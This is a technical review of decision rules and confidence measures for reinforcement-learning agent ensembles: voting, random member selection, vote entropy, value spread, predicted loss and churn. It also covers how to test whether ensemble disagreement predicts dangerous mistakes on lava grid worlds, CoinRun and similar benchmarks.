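Random choice is dangerous when a few members are badly wrong. Suppose one of nine members favours a fatal action in some state and the other eight favour a safe one. A majority vote always selects the safe action, but drawing a new random member at each step selects the fatal one with probability 1/9, or about 11%. If the agent must pass through five such states, the risk of a fatal action is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 44.5%.

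Drawing one member for the whole episode can be better or worse than this. If the same member is wrong in all five states, the risk stays at 11%, because the other eight are safe throughout. If a different member is wrong in each state, five of the nine would make a fatal mistake somewhere, and the risk rises to 56%. The vote is safe in both cases and, as in Breiman's example, does worse than a random draw only where most members are wrong.

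Random choice is still useful during training, because a learning agent has to try actions that most members do not favour. Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where there is a small reward, and a much larger one waits at the far right. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, so there is little time for detours. The experiment compared three agents with the same network design, which differed in how they chose actions during training:

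- Bootstrapped DQN drew one head per episode.
- "Thompson DQN" drew a new head at every step.
- "Ensemble DQN" followed the majority vote.

Each agent had 2,000 episodes to learn and passed once it had completed 100 episodes with the best possible reward. Only bootstrapped DQN passed when the chains were long.

Suppose that one head in ten favours "right" along a stretch of ten unexplored states, while the others favour "left". If the agent draws one head for the whole episode, it crosses the stretch in one episode out of ten. If it draws a new head at every step, it has a one in ten billion chance of drawing that head ten times in a row. Under a vote, "right" always loses, so the agent never finds out whether that head was correct. Osband and colleagues call the ability to carry out an exploratory plan over many steps *deep exploration*. For strategies that lack it, they give a lower bound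 of 99 + 2^(N−11) on the expected number of episodes needed in a chain of N states. This is 611 for 20 states and more than half a million for 30.

Chourasia and Singla found a similar pattern on grid-world puzzles in which the agent earns a reward only for solving the whole task, for example by finding the right key and unlocking a door. They trained ensembles of ten on 48 random maps per puzzle. On a puzzle with six connected rooms, drawing a random member for each episode earned 0.47, majority vote 0.13, rank voting 0.01 and averaging 0.00. On a puzzle where the agent had to search a corridor for a key, the figures were 0.90, 0.53, 0.09 and 0.10, in the same order. On a third puzzle, majority vote earned 0.37, almost as much as the random draw, which earned 0.38.

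Their explanation is *proportional representation*. Under a lottery, a minority of the members decides a share of the episodes proportional to its size, so the agent sometimes tries the minority's plans. They also designed rules that elect a small committee of actions and pick one at random, and the best of these rules explored at least as well as the lottery on all four puzzles. These scores come from agents that were still learning, so they support using a random member to collect data but are weak evidence about which rule to use after training.

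### Voting throughout training

Voting during training worked better on Atari games than one would expect from the chain experiment. In *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, Chen and colleagues trained networks with ten heads on 49 games for 40 million frames each. Their Ensemble Voting agent followed the majority vote at every step, apart from occasional random actions. Its best average score over 100 consecutive episodes was higher than bootstrapped DQN's in 41 games, lower in seven and equal in one. By the same measure, it beat a single Double DQN in 37 games.

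The likely reason is that few Atari games need deep exploration. Osband and colleagues note that in many of them, small rewards always lie on the way to a high score, so an agent can improve by following them. In Montezuma's Revenge, known for its distant rewards, none of the methods scored more than a few points.

A fourth method chose the action with the highest average Q-value plus 0.1 times the standard deviation across the heads. It had the best result of the four methods in 30 games, compared with nine for Ensemble Voting. This rule adds a bonus for disagreement to Q-averaging, which helps the agent explore during training. After training, a cautious agent should instead avoid the actions about which the heads disagree most.

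Chen and colleagues ran each game only twice. Each method also learned from the moves it chose, so voting could score higher because it produced better training data, or because it chose better moves using networks no better than those of the other methods.

### The curse of diversity

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, separated these effects by training each ensemble once and testing the same networks under both rules. They used bootstrapped DQN without masks, with ten completely separate networks and a shared replay buffer of a million moves. In the tests, either all ten networks voted at every step, or one network, drawn at random, played the whole episode. The comparison covered 55 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training per game and five runs of each.

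Voting significantly improved performance in almost all games. But in most games, the individual members performed worse than a single Double DQN trained on the same number of frames with a network of the same size. Voting often, but not always, made up for this loss, which Lin and colleagues call the *curse of diversity*. They believe earlier researchers missed it because their reports often gave only the combined ensemble's score.

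In most games where bootstrapped DQN's voting ensemble beat Double DQN, its individual members did significantly worse than Double DQN. The advantage in those games came mostly from the vote, rather than from the better exploration that some earlier work had credited. Exploration may still have helped, with the members' drop in performance hiding its effect.

#### The tandem experiment

Lin and colleagues suspected that the members were weak because each had chosen only a tenth of the moves it learned from. To test this, they trained Double DQNs in pairs, with both networks in a pair learning from identical batches drawn from a shared replay buffer. One network, the active agent, played 90% of the episodes, and the other, the passive agent, played 10%. Any systematic difference between them had to come from how much of the data each had produced.

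The passive agent did much worse. The gap was about as large as the one between a single Double DQN and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games.

The three set-ups can be compared as ensembles of ten that differ in how many members are identical. A single Double DQN is equivalent to ten identical members. The tandem corresponds to nine identical members and one that differs, the passive agent. In bootstrapped DQN all ten differ, so each is in a position like the passive agent's. Fujimoto and colleagues had found a similar problem in agents that learn only from another agent's moves.

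The ensemble members did better than the passive agent. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that ten different players visit a wider range of situations and that this variety is valuable in itself.

Several obvious remedies failed:

- A larger replay buffer helped in two of four simulated robot tasks, but did not consistently help in the Atari games.
- Drawing at least half of each member's training examples from its own episodes made no difference.
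- Switching the acting member at every step did not help either, since each member still produced a tenth of the data.
- Training each member on a random three quarters of the moves made performance worse in the games they tested. Osband and colleagues had found such masks harmless.

#### Diversity against the gain from voting

The loss shrinks when the members are more alike. In four games, Lin and colleagues reduced the number of members or let them share more layers. They measured diversity by vote entropy, which is zero when all members favour the same action and rises as the votes spread out. Both changes lowered the entropy and improved the individual members, but reduced the gain from voting. This makes sense, because a vote can only correct a mistake that some members do not make. When they repeated the layer-sharing test with a larger buffer, the same trade-off appeared in every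 game except Space Invaders, where the gain from voting seemed to grow slightly.

Ten members that always agree play no better by vote than any one of them alone, so low entropy does not show that an ensemble is good.

Lin and colleagues propose Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning to improve the members without making them share layers. Each network gets extra outputs that learn to predict the Q-values of the other nine, but only its original output votes on actions. Training the extra outputs is meant to make the earlier layers learn features that are useful for moves the network would not have chosen itself. These outputs add at most 5% to the number of weights. The method improved both the individual members and their vote, which had the best overall score on the 55 games. Sharing three layers also improved the members but not the vote, probably because the members had become too similar.

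For an ensemble whose members train on shared moves, these results support choosing a random member to act in each training episode and taking a majority vote after training. They are also evidence against using a random member as the final controller, since one Double DQN trained alone would usually play better. Training the members separately, as Kenton and colleagues did, avoids this problem if enough moves are available.

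### Mixing two good plans

Voting can also give poor results even if every member plays well. Hans and Udluft warn that there may be two equally good ways to complete a task and that mixing them may produce a worse one.

Suppose the agent on the lava board stands in cell X, with the lava directly above it and the goal beyond the lava. Cell Y is immediately to the right of X. Nine members have learned three different routes:

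| Members | Move in X | Move in Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | left | left |
| Three | right | right |
| Two | right | up |

Each route goes around the lava and reaches the goal well within the fifty steps allowed, so any member would succeed alone. In X, "right" wins the vote by five to four, and the agent moves to Y. There, "left" has four votes, "right" three and "up" two, so the agent moves back to X. The state and the votes are now the same as at the start, so the agent goes back and forth until the episode ends with a reward of 0.

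Averaging can cause the same loop. All safe moves on this board have the same true value, so small errors in the estimates determine which one has the highest average. A discount makes this less likely because it gives shorter routes higher values, so the members are more likely to rank the same short route highest.

Conflict between members can be worse when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. If half of the members steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average of their actions leads into it. Such conflicts are not inevitable, since Lin and colleagues averaged the members' actions in simulated robot tasks and this often improved the result considerably. When the agent chooses from a short list of separate actions, a vote at least guarantees an action that some member recommends.

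Following a single member for the whole episode avoids mixing and gives the agent one consistent plan. The member can be drawn at random, but the draw may select a poor one. Hans and Udluft describe an alternative, suggested to them by van Hasselt, of selecting the "most agreeable" member, the one whose greedy action most often wins the vote. The designer can find this member by running all members on a set of test situations and counting how often each is on the winning side. A member that often disagrees with the others is then unlikely to be selected.

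Hans and Udluft did not include this rule in their experiments. Its main drawback is that the other members no longer correct the chosen one, which may favour the fatal action in the very states where it differs from the rest. The agent can still compare the chosen member's action with the others' votes at every step, but this takes as much computation as voting. A simpler safeguard is for a voting agent to follow one member for the rest of the episode once it returns to a state it has already visited in that episode.

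## Turning votes into a measure of confidence

An agent that follows the majority makes the same move after a vote of nine to nothing as after a vote of five to four. To read confidence from the vote, the designer has to turn it into a number. Let K be the number of members and pₐ the fraction of them whose greedy action is a. Four measures use only the votes:

- The *vote share* is the largest pₐ.
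- The *margin* is the number of votes for the most popular action minus the number for the runner-up.
- *Vote entropy* is −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ, in bits, where actions without votes count as zero.
- *Pairwise disagreement* is the fraction of pairs of members whose greedy actions differ.

The table applies them to nine members choosing among four moves.

| Votes | Vote share | Margin | Vote entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
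| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9-0-0-0 | 100% | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7-1-1-0 | 78% | 6 | 0.99 | 42% |
| 5-4-0-0 | 56% | 1 | 0.99 | 56% |
| 5-2-1-1 | 56% | 3 | 1.66 | 69% |
| 3-2-2-2 | 33% | 1 | 1.97 | 83% |

The 7-1-1 and 5-4 votes have almost the same entropy, but the 7-1-1 result is much more secure. A single changed vote reverses the 5-4 result, while four votes have to change before another action overtakes the winner of the 7-1-1 vote. A 5-2-1-1 vote has much higher entropy than a 5-4 vote, which would imply more doubt, even though its winner has a larger lead. Entropy measures how scattered the votes are, so it suited Lin and colleagues' comparison of ensemble diversity. The share and the margin are easier to interpret when deciding whether to trust the winning action.

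Vote entropy comes from research on labelling data. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (1996) used it to choose which examples people should label. In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011), the average normalized entropy was 0.25 for words a language program classified correctly and 0.66 for words it got wrong. *DiscoUQ* (2026) uses vote share and vote entropy as baseline confidence scores for groups of five language-model agents.

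"Normalized entropy" can mean different things. The 1996 work divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of members, while *DiscoUQ* divides it by the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For the 7-1-1 vote among four moves, the first method gives 0.31 and the second 0.49, so a threshold chosen for one method doesn't work for the other.

### Votes and values answer different questions

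Suppose three members assign two actions the values (10, 9), (50, 49) and (−3, −4). All three rank the first action higher, so its vote share is 100%. But their estimates of that action's value range from −3 to 50. The *value spread*, the standard deviation of these estimates across members, is about 22.6.

If the agent must take one of these two actions, this spread doesn't affect the choice, because every member values the first action exactly 1 higher than the second. The spread matters if the agent could also stop or ask a person, because the members' estimates differ on whether continuing is worth anything. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction. The distribution of votes reflects uncertainty about which action is best, because each vote depends on a member's values for all actions, while the spread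 for one action reflects uncertainty about that action's value.

Members can easily agree on the ranking of actions while disagreeing on their values. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues note in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) that the values of different actions in one state are often correlated. A member that overestimates one move on an unfamiliar board may therefore overestimate the others too, which raises the spread of values across members without changing its vote. The standard deviation of the *difference* between two actions' values removes this shared error, and is zero in the example above.

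#### The coefficient of variation

Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the value spread by ten. The *coefficient of variation* removes this dependence on scale by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, calculated it for ten networks that controlled a simulated car. For the chosen actions, it averaged about 0.04 in familiar traffic and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases. They therefore treated anything above 0.2 as too uncertain.

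The coefficient of variation is hard to interpret when values can be close to zero or negative, as in this task, where the reward is −1 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the coefficient is 0.06 if an action's mean value is 0.8 but 0.5 if the mean is 0.1, although the members disagree by the same amount. If the mean is −0.5, the coefficient is −0.1, so a test that accepts values below 0.2 would accept the action even though the members predict a bad outcome. Using the absolute value of the mean removes the negative sign, but the coefficient is still inflated near zero. The plain standard deviation is the better choice in a task with known limits on the total reward, such as the lava board.

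#### Separating doubt from chance

Ordinary Q-networks predict only an average, so neither their votes nor the spread of their values measures the role of chance. Some networks instead predict *quantiles* of the total reward, the levels below which given fractions of the outcomes fall. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes how an ensemble of such networks can measure both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic measure is the variance across members for each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric measure is the variance of the distribution obtained by averaging the members' predicted distributions.

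On the slippery floor, where a step reaches the goal nine times in ten and otherwise ends in lava, well-trained members would all predict the same distribution. The epistemic variance would be zero and the aleatoric variance 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6. The ensemble's output could therefore indicate both high confidence in the odds and a serious risk in taking the step.

### Near ties and costly disagreements

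Votes can also split when the members almost agree on the values. If five members value two moves at (0.80, 0.79) and four value them at (0.79, 0.80), the vote is as close as possible, but each member's values for the two moves differ by only 0.01.

The *action gap* is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. According to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), a smaller gap makes an agent more likely to confuse the two actions but reduces the loss from doing so. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that when gaps are small, even noise that averages zero can change the greedy action. Random errors can therefore split a vote even in a familiar state if its action gap is small.

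If no estimate is off by more than Λ, the greedy action is at most 2Λ worse than the best one. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this bound in its analysis. The worst case occurs when the network underestimates the best action by Λ and overestimates another by Λ. With Λ = 0.03, two actions truly worth 0.50 and 0.45 can swap places in the network's ranking, but two worth 0.50 and 0.40 cannot. The bound is reassuring only where Λ is small, and Λ is unknown on an unfamiliar board.

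A designer can account for near ties by weighting each dissenting vote by the loss that the dissenting member predicts:

L(a) = (1/K) Σₖ [maxₐ' Qₖ(s,a') − Qₖ(s,a)]

Here a is the action the agent is about to take. Each member adds to the sum the difference between its value for its greedy action and its value for a, which is zero if a is its greedy action.

In the near tie, four members each predict a loss of 0.01, so L = 0.04/9, or about 0.004. If eight of nine members favour a move, but the ninth predicts that it leads into lava (−1) and that another move reaches the goal (+1), then L = 2/9, or about 0.22. The vote share is higher than in the near tie (89% against 56%), but the predicted loss is fifty times as large.

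L also shows when an action has won the vote even though at least one network values it far below another action. In the earlier example with values of (0.50, 0.49), (0.50, 0.49) and (−1, 0.49), the first action wins the vote but has L = 0.50, while the second has L = 0.007. The action with the highest average Q-value always has the lowest L, because the maximum in the formula doesn't depend on a.

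*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* uses a similar weighting to train a policy, so that confusing two actions counts for more when the gap between their values is large, but it does not test L as a measure of confidence. Because L is an average, one wildly wrong network can dominate it. Limiting every Q-value to the range of possible rewards helps. On the lava board, an estimate of 5 would count as 1. L and the vote share are best recorded together. A low share with a low L suggests a near tie, while a high share with a high L means that a few members predict a much worse result than the others do.

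### What a small ensemble can miss

The ensemble's members are a small sample of the networks that training could have produced. Suppose that in some state 90% of those possible networks would choose the same action and 10% would choose differently. The chance that K independently trained members all choose the majority's action is 0.9 to the power K, which is 59% for five members, 39% for nine and 12% for twenty. An ensemble of five would therefore be unanimous more often than not, despite the 10% disagreement.

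A unanimous vote of nine networks is compatible with a dissent rate of up to about 28%, since a higher rate would produce such a vote less than 5% of the time. The limit is 45% for five networks and 14% for twenty. A split vote is just as imprecise. A share of seven out of nine has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and halving this error takes four times as many networks.

Polling the ensemble again in the next state doesn't solve the problem, because the same nine networks vote each time. If none of them has learned that purple cells are dangerous, they won't disagree about any purple cell.

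Estimates of value spread also suffer from small samples. With nine members whose estimates follow a normal distribution, the measured standard deviation can easily be 40% too high or too low. Clements and colleagues argued that two networks are enough if each predicts many quantiles, since every quantile provides another comparison. With N quantiles, their estimate is

σ = √[(1/2N) Σᵢ (qᵢᴬ − qᵢᴮ)²]

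where qᵢᴬ and qᵢᴮ are the two networks' values for quantile i. They calculated that it comes within 21% of the true figure for 32 quantiles and within 8% for 200, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the errors of different quantiles are independent, which is doubtful when one network produces all of them. Their method also trains both networks towards the average of their estimates, a shared target of the kind that can hide uncertainty. And it measures spread in value, so it doesn't replace the missing votes.

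### What the agent's moves reveal

The agent's moves alone reveal little about the votes behind them. Majority voting and averaging each produce a single action, which doesn't show whether any members disagreed. If the program draws a new random member at every step, a single move shows only that at least one member ranks that action highest. An observer who saw the agent in the same state 100 times could estimate each action's share of the votes to within a few percentage points, but an agent on the lava board may rarely meet the same arrangement twice. If the program draws one member per episode, the observer also needs to watch many episodes.

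The agent should therefore publish the votes along with the action. Better still, it can log every member's Q-values, which are enough to calculate every measure based on votes or average values. For nine members and four moves, that is 36 numbers per step.

An observer who can't run the whole ensemble can draw two different members at random and check whether their greedy actions differ. The probability that they differ equals the pairwise disagreement, which is 42% for a 7-1-1 vote. One check is almost useless for judging a particular action, but repeating it over many states gives a good estimate of how much the members disagree on average.

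### Disagreement that carries no information

A Q-network often chooses a different action from a slightly earlier version of itself. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared networks before and after one training update on 15 Atari games. On average, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states for a Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but it took only about one.

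In the game Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped improving, so most of these changes can't reflect new knowledge about how to play. Schaul and colleagues attribute this *policy churn* mainly to noisy updates in deep networks, where training on a few states alters the outputs for all other states.

Near ties explain some of the churn. A method that widens action gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions reduced churn substantially. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) had emphasized the importance of such gaps. But most changes were between buttons with different effects. These changes could still be harmless, because different moves can lead to the same result, such as going up and then left or left and then up.

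Each member of a finished ensemble is a snapshot of this process, and one more update would have changed some of its votes. The Pong figure gives a rough estimate of the resulting disagreement. A vote that leaves its usual action for one update and then returns counts as two changes, so a 5% rate of change means at least 2.5% of votes are away from their usual action at any moment. If this happened independently to each of nine members and equally often in all states, churn alone would cause at least one member to dissent in about 20% of states. If the changes are concentrated in near ties, they affect fewer states, but more often.

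It is better to measure this background noise than to borrow a figure from Atari. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the average change in a network's output on inputs outside the latest training batch. The same comparison works for votes:

1. Save several copies of each member late in training, when its score has stopped improving.
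2. On a set of test states, count how often two copies of the same member have different greedy actions.
3. Count how often two different members have different greedy actions.

If copies of one member differ in 6% of states and different members differ in 8%, churn could explain most of the disagreement, but if different members differ in 30%, most of it has another cause. The designer can also have each member's saved copies vote first, so that a dissenting vote counts only if it persists. Tang and Berseth reduced churn during training by penalizing changes on a separate batch of data, which also improved learning. Their experiments didn't measure agreement between separately trained networks, so the effect on votes is unknown.

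Removing churn makes the remaining disagreement more stable, but that disagreement does not necessarily reflect unfamiliar states. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), Khan and Šiljak tested a simulated robot task and found that the spread among models predicting the robot's surroundings was a fair measure of difficulty but a poor detector of novelty.

### Agreement between training runs in "Ask Your Advisor"

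A table in *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much repeated training runs can differ, even on a small problem. The paper's program, ARIA, decides at certain points in a long task whether a cheap language model should continue alone or consult a stronger one. ARIA stores its action values in a table rather than a neural network. The 24 possible states describe the stage of the task, whether errors have appeared and whether the cheap model has already consulted the stronger one.

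They trained ARIA three times on each of three benchmarks and listed how many runs favoured consulting in each state. Counting the unanimous states gives these totals:

| Benchmark | States listed | All three runs consult | All three continue alone | Runs split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | 17 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Command-line tasks | 17 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Customer service | 13 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

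The runs agreed in 21 of 47 cases, or 45%. Three coin flips would all match 25% of the time, so this is better than chance but not by much. Sowietzki and colleagues call the agreement "limited overall". They single out one state in which eight of the nine runs favoured consulting again. This state comes just before the final answer, after an earlier consultation and with no sign of errors. The nine runs come from three different benchmarks, so they did not all vote on the same task.

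Some of the agreement may also come from missing data. A run that never visited a state continues without advice by default, which looks the same in the table as having learned that advice isn't worth asking for. Randomized prior functions address a similar problem in Q-networks.

Despite limited agreement among the runs, the cheap model solved 48% of the software tasks with ARIA, compared with 18% alone. Some splits may have been near ties, and some may have concerned states that rarely occur. On the customer-service benchmark, the runs consulted at similar rates during training, but their choices in individual states kept changing. A test of agreement therefore has to compare actions state by state, because the overall rates would not show these changes.

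### Continuous actions

If an action is a number, such as a steering angle, the members rarely propose exactly the same one. Duell and Udluft, in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), therefore replaced majority voting with rules based on how close the proposals are. The simplest rule divides the range of actions into bins and picks the fullest bin. This can separate close proposals, such as 0.49 and 0.51, while grouping distant ones, such as 0.51 and 0.99.

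Another rule calculates a density for each proposal and picks the proposal with the highest:

dᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / r²)

Each member j adds nearly 1 to the density at aᵢ if its proposal is close to aᵢ, and nearly 0 if it is far away. Dividing the highest density by the number of members gives a continuous version of the vote share. Suppose four members propose 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and −0.60. With r = 0.1, the second proposal wins with a share of 72%. With r = 0.001, the value that Duell and Udluft used, no two proposals count as close and every share is 25%. They were trying to choose good actions, and all the rules they tried did about equally well with 25 members. Someone measuring confidence needs to choose r according to how large a difference in the action matters.

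Variance is a common alternative to votes. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained five networks to imitate recorded driving. Their score for an action a is aᵀΣa, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the five networks' proposed actions. An action counts as uncertain if its score exceeds that of 98% of the recorded actions. As they note, the score depends on the action's size as well as its direction, so doubling the action quadruples the score.

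This score can also miss dangerous disagreement. Suppose half the members of an ensemble steer 0.8 to the left around an obstacle, half steer 0.8 to the right, and all apply full throttle. If the chosen action is to drive straight ahead at full throttle, the score is zero because it only includes disagreement along the direction of that action. Adding the variances of steering and throttle gives 0.64, which shows the disagreement.

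*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the average distance between action sequences drawn from a robot's policy and from each ensemble member. This avoids depending on the size of the chosen action. However, if the members' actions are random, the distance is above zero even when the members are identical, so it should be compared with the distance between repeated draws from a single member.

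Both variance and distance are high when the members propose two equally good routes, which is the continuous version of a near tie. If each member also has a Q-network that can evaluate any action, the predicted loss L solves this as before, by comparing the value each member gives to its own proposal with the value it gives to the chosen action. When half the members propose steering right, L is still small for steering left if the Q-networks give both routes similarly high values. L is large for driving straight into the obstacle.

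## Testing whether disagreement predicts mistakes

Agreement is useful as a warning only if it tends to be low just before the agent makes a mistake. The designer can check this by running the trained ensemble in unfamiliar situations and comparing agreement at each step with what happens next.

### A test procedure

1. Set aside whole environments before training. On the lava board, this means reserving complete layouts, not random moves from boards the agent trains on. Neighbouring moves in an episode are almost identical, so a random split would put near copies of the training data into the test. Use some of the reserved boards to choose the measure and the threshold, and the rest for the final test.
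2. Define a mistake in advance. "The agent enters the lava within three steps" is easy to record. A stricter definition asks whether the action itself was wrong, which the designer can check by playing out the episode from the same state with each possible action.
3. Run the ensemble with the rule it will use later, such as majority vote. At every step, record all Q-values, the step number and whether a mistake followed.
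4. For each possible threshold, calculate the *true-alarm rate*, which is the fraction of dangerous steps that set off the alarm, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the same fraction for safe steps. Plotting one against the other gives the *ROC curve*.
5. Do the same for simpler signals that need no ensemble.
6. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole episodes, because the steps within an episode are not independent.

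The choice of definition matters, because under the stricter one a split vote between two equally good moves is a false alarm.

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) shows why the test has to use the agent's own task. It checks single networks that predict quantiles of the total reward, playing out Atari episodes to establish which action was safer. In Breakout, one type of network picked the safer action 81% of the time in the states it rated riskiest, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the highest average. In Seaquest, the same type of network was right only 24–34% of the time, worse than chance.

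### Reading the ROC curve

Suppose an ensemble of nine Q-networks plays 1,000 steps on unfamiliar boards, and 10 of these steps are dangerous. The table shows made-up results for three thresholds.

| Alarm if the winning action has | Dangerous steps detected | False alarms | True-alarm rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 votes or fewer | 5 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 50% | 1% | 33% |
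| 7 votes or fewer | 8 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 8 votes or fewer | 9 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 90% | 20% | 4% |

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarizes all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous step has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. A random alarm scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Connecting the three points in the table and the plot's corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of about 0.92.

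At the middle threshold, only 8 of 58 alarms are real, because there are 99 times as many safe steps as dangerous ones and 5% of the safe steps trigger an alarm. To make half of the alarms real with the same detection rate, the designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.8%. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were dangerous, the original rates would give 80 true alarms and 45 false ones.

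A second summary, the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC), reflects this problem because it uses the fraction of alarms that are real. *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts the situations in which a trained agent will fail, reports an AUROC of 0.81 but an AUPRC of only 0.20 on one set of unfamiliar situations. Designers who expect mistakes to be rare should report both.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous step than to raise a false alarm. The second threshold in the table detects three more dangerous steps than the first, but raises about 40 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous step is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

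Rates per step can also mislead about whole episodes. If false alarms were independent across steps, a 5% rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in 92% of safe fifty-step episodes. In practice false alarms tend to cluster, so the percentage would be lower, but the designer should measure it.

Finally, ten dangerous steps are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. Detecting eight of them is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The test needs enough boards to produce many separate mistakes, which is difficult if the agent is good.

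### Baselines that disagreement has to beat

An AUC above 0.5 doesn't justify training nine networks if one network predicts mistakes just as well. One baseline is a single Q-network's action gap, the difference between its two highest action values. Another is the value of its greedy action, which may be low when the network has learned about lava and a fall is likely. Averaging the members' values gives a stronger version of this second baseline, and comparing disagreement with that average shows whether disagreement adds any information.

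The number of steps since the start of the episode is a good baseline for predicting errors. Khan and Šiljak tested three models that predict how a simulated robot will move a block. For predictions one step ahead, disagreement detected the largest quarter of the errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Over longer predictions, both errors and disagreement grew with every step, so when all steps were pooled, a step counter ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. To remove this effect, they compared only predictions of the same length and found a weak correlation of 0.19 to 0.28 between disagreement and error.

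Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used two controls for the same problem in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They had a DQN land a simulated spacecraft and disturbed the landing from a fixed step onwards, for example by adding sensor noise or jamming an engine. They compared each detector's score at each disturbed step with its score at the same step of a matching undisturbed episode. One of the eight detectors had seemed good because its score changed over the course of every episode, but its performance fell to 0.539 in this comparison.

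Their other control is to calculate the AUROC on undisturbed episodes as if a disturbance had begun at the usual step. Any result above 0.5 must come from drift, so they subtract the excess. A detector with 0.80 on disturbed episodes and 0.65 on undisturbed ones would get an adjusted score of 0.65.

In the matched comparison, disagreement scored 0.720 and came fourth of the eight detectors. The best detector, which scored 0.874, compared the predicted next state with the actual one. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with an average AUPRC of 0.866 for disagreement and 0.913 for prediction error. Prediction error scored higher in all six environments. But it is available only after the agent has acted, while disagreement can give a warning beforehand.

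The ensemble in *OOD-RL-Bench* consists of models that predict the next state, so its score doesn't apply to Q-networks. The benchmark tests whether a detector can identify disturbances, not the agent's mistakes. An agent may land safely despite a noisy sensor, or crash without any disturbance.

A test of whether an ensemble's disagreement predicts mistakes should include a comparison with flagging actions at random, equally often, because random flagging can be hard to beat. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert. It used 19 environments and measures taken from a single network, such as the difference between its two highest action probabilities. Handing over at random, with a well-chosen frequency, did better than more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came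 first in more than three of the 19.

### Catastrophes on lava boards and in CoinRun

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an ensemble makes fewer dangerous mistakes and whether it can predict the ones it still makes. They counted entering lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. The agent saw the whole 5 by 5 board in one version, but in a harder version it saw only the 3 by 3 area around it and had to uncover the rest.

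A single DQN still entered the lava on some unseen boards after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the Q-values of nine DQNs significantly reduced how often this happened, even with very few training boards. Kenton and colleagues also tried a majority vote, but their main results are for averaging and so provide only indirect evidence about voting.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to recognize moves into lava and block them. This reduced catastrophes as well, but with more than 100 training boards, the agent with the classifier solved fewer unseen boards than a plain DQN. They suggest that the classifier blocked too many safe moves. An alarm based on disagreement can also go off for too many safe moves.

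The second environment was a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The agent gained 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for falling into lava. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps and usually also trains a network to estimate the value of each state. They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels.

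Neither a majority vote among the five agents nor averaging their outputs significantly reduced catastrophes in unseen CoinRun levels. The only improvement, a slight one, came with 10 training levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect the reason is the delay between mistake and catastrophe. On the lava board, the agent enters the lava immediately after choosing the wrong move, whereas in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later.

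They then tested whether the five agents' value estimates could predict a fall. The doubt score was

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The weights α and β determine how much each counts. Setting β to zero gives the average value alone, which is the baseline that matters here. They played one episode on each of 1,000 unseen levels and drew ROC curves for a fall within 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps.

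With 10 training levels and a window of one step, the average and σ together predicted falls better than the average alone. Adding σ helped less over longer windows and with more training levels. The smaller benefit with more training levels may be because those agents estimate values more accurately, so the average already provides most of the information needed to predict falls.

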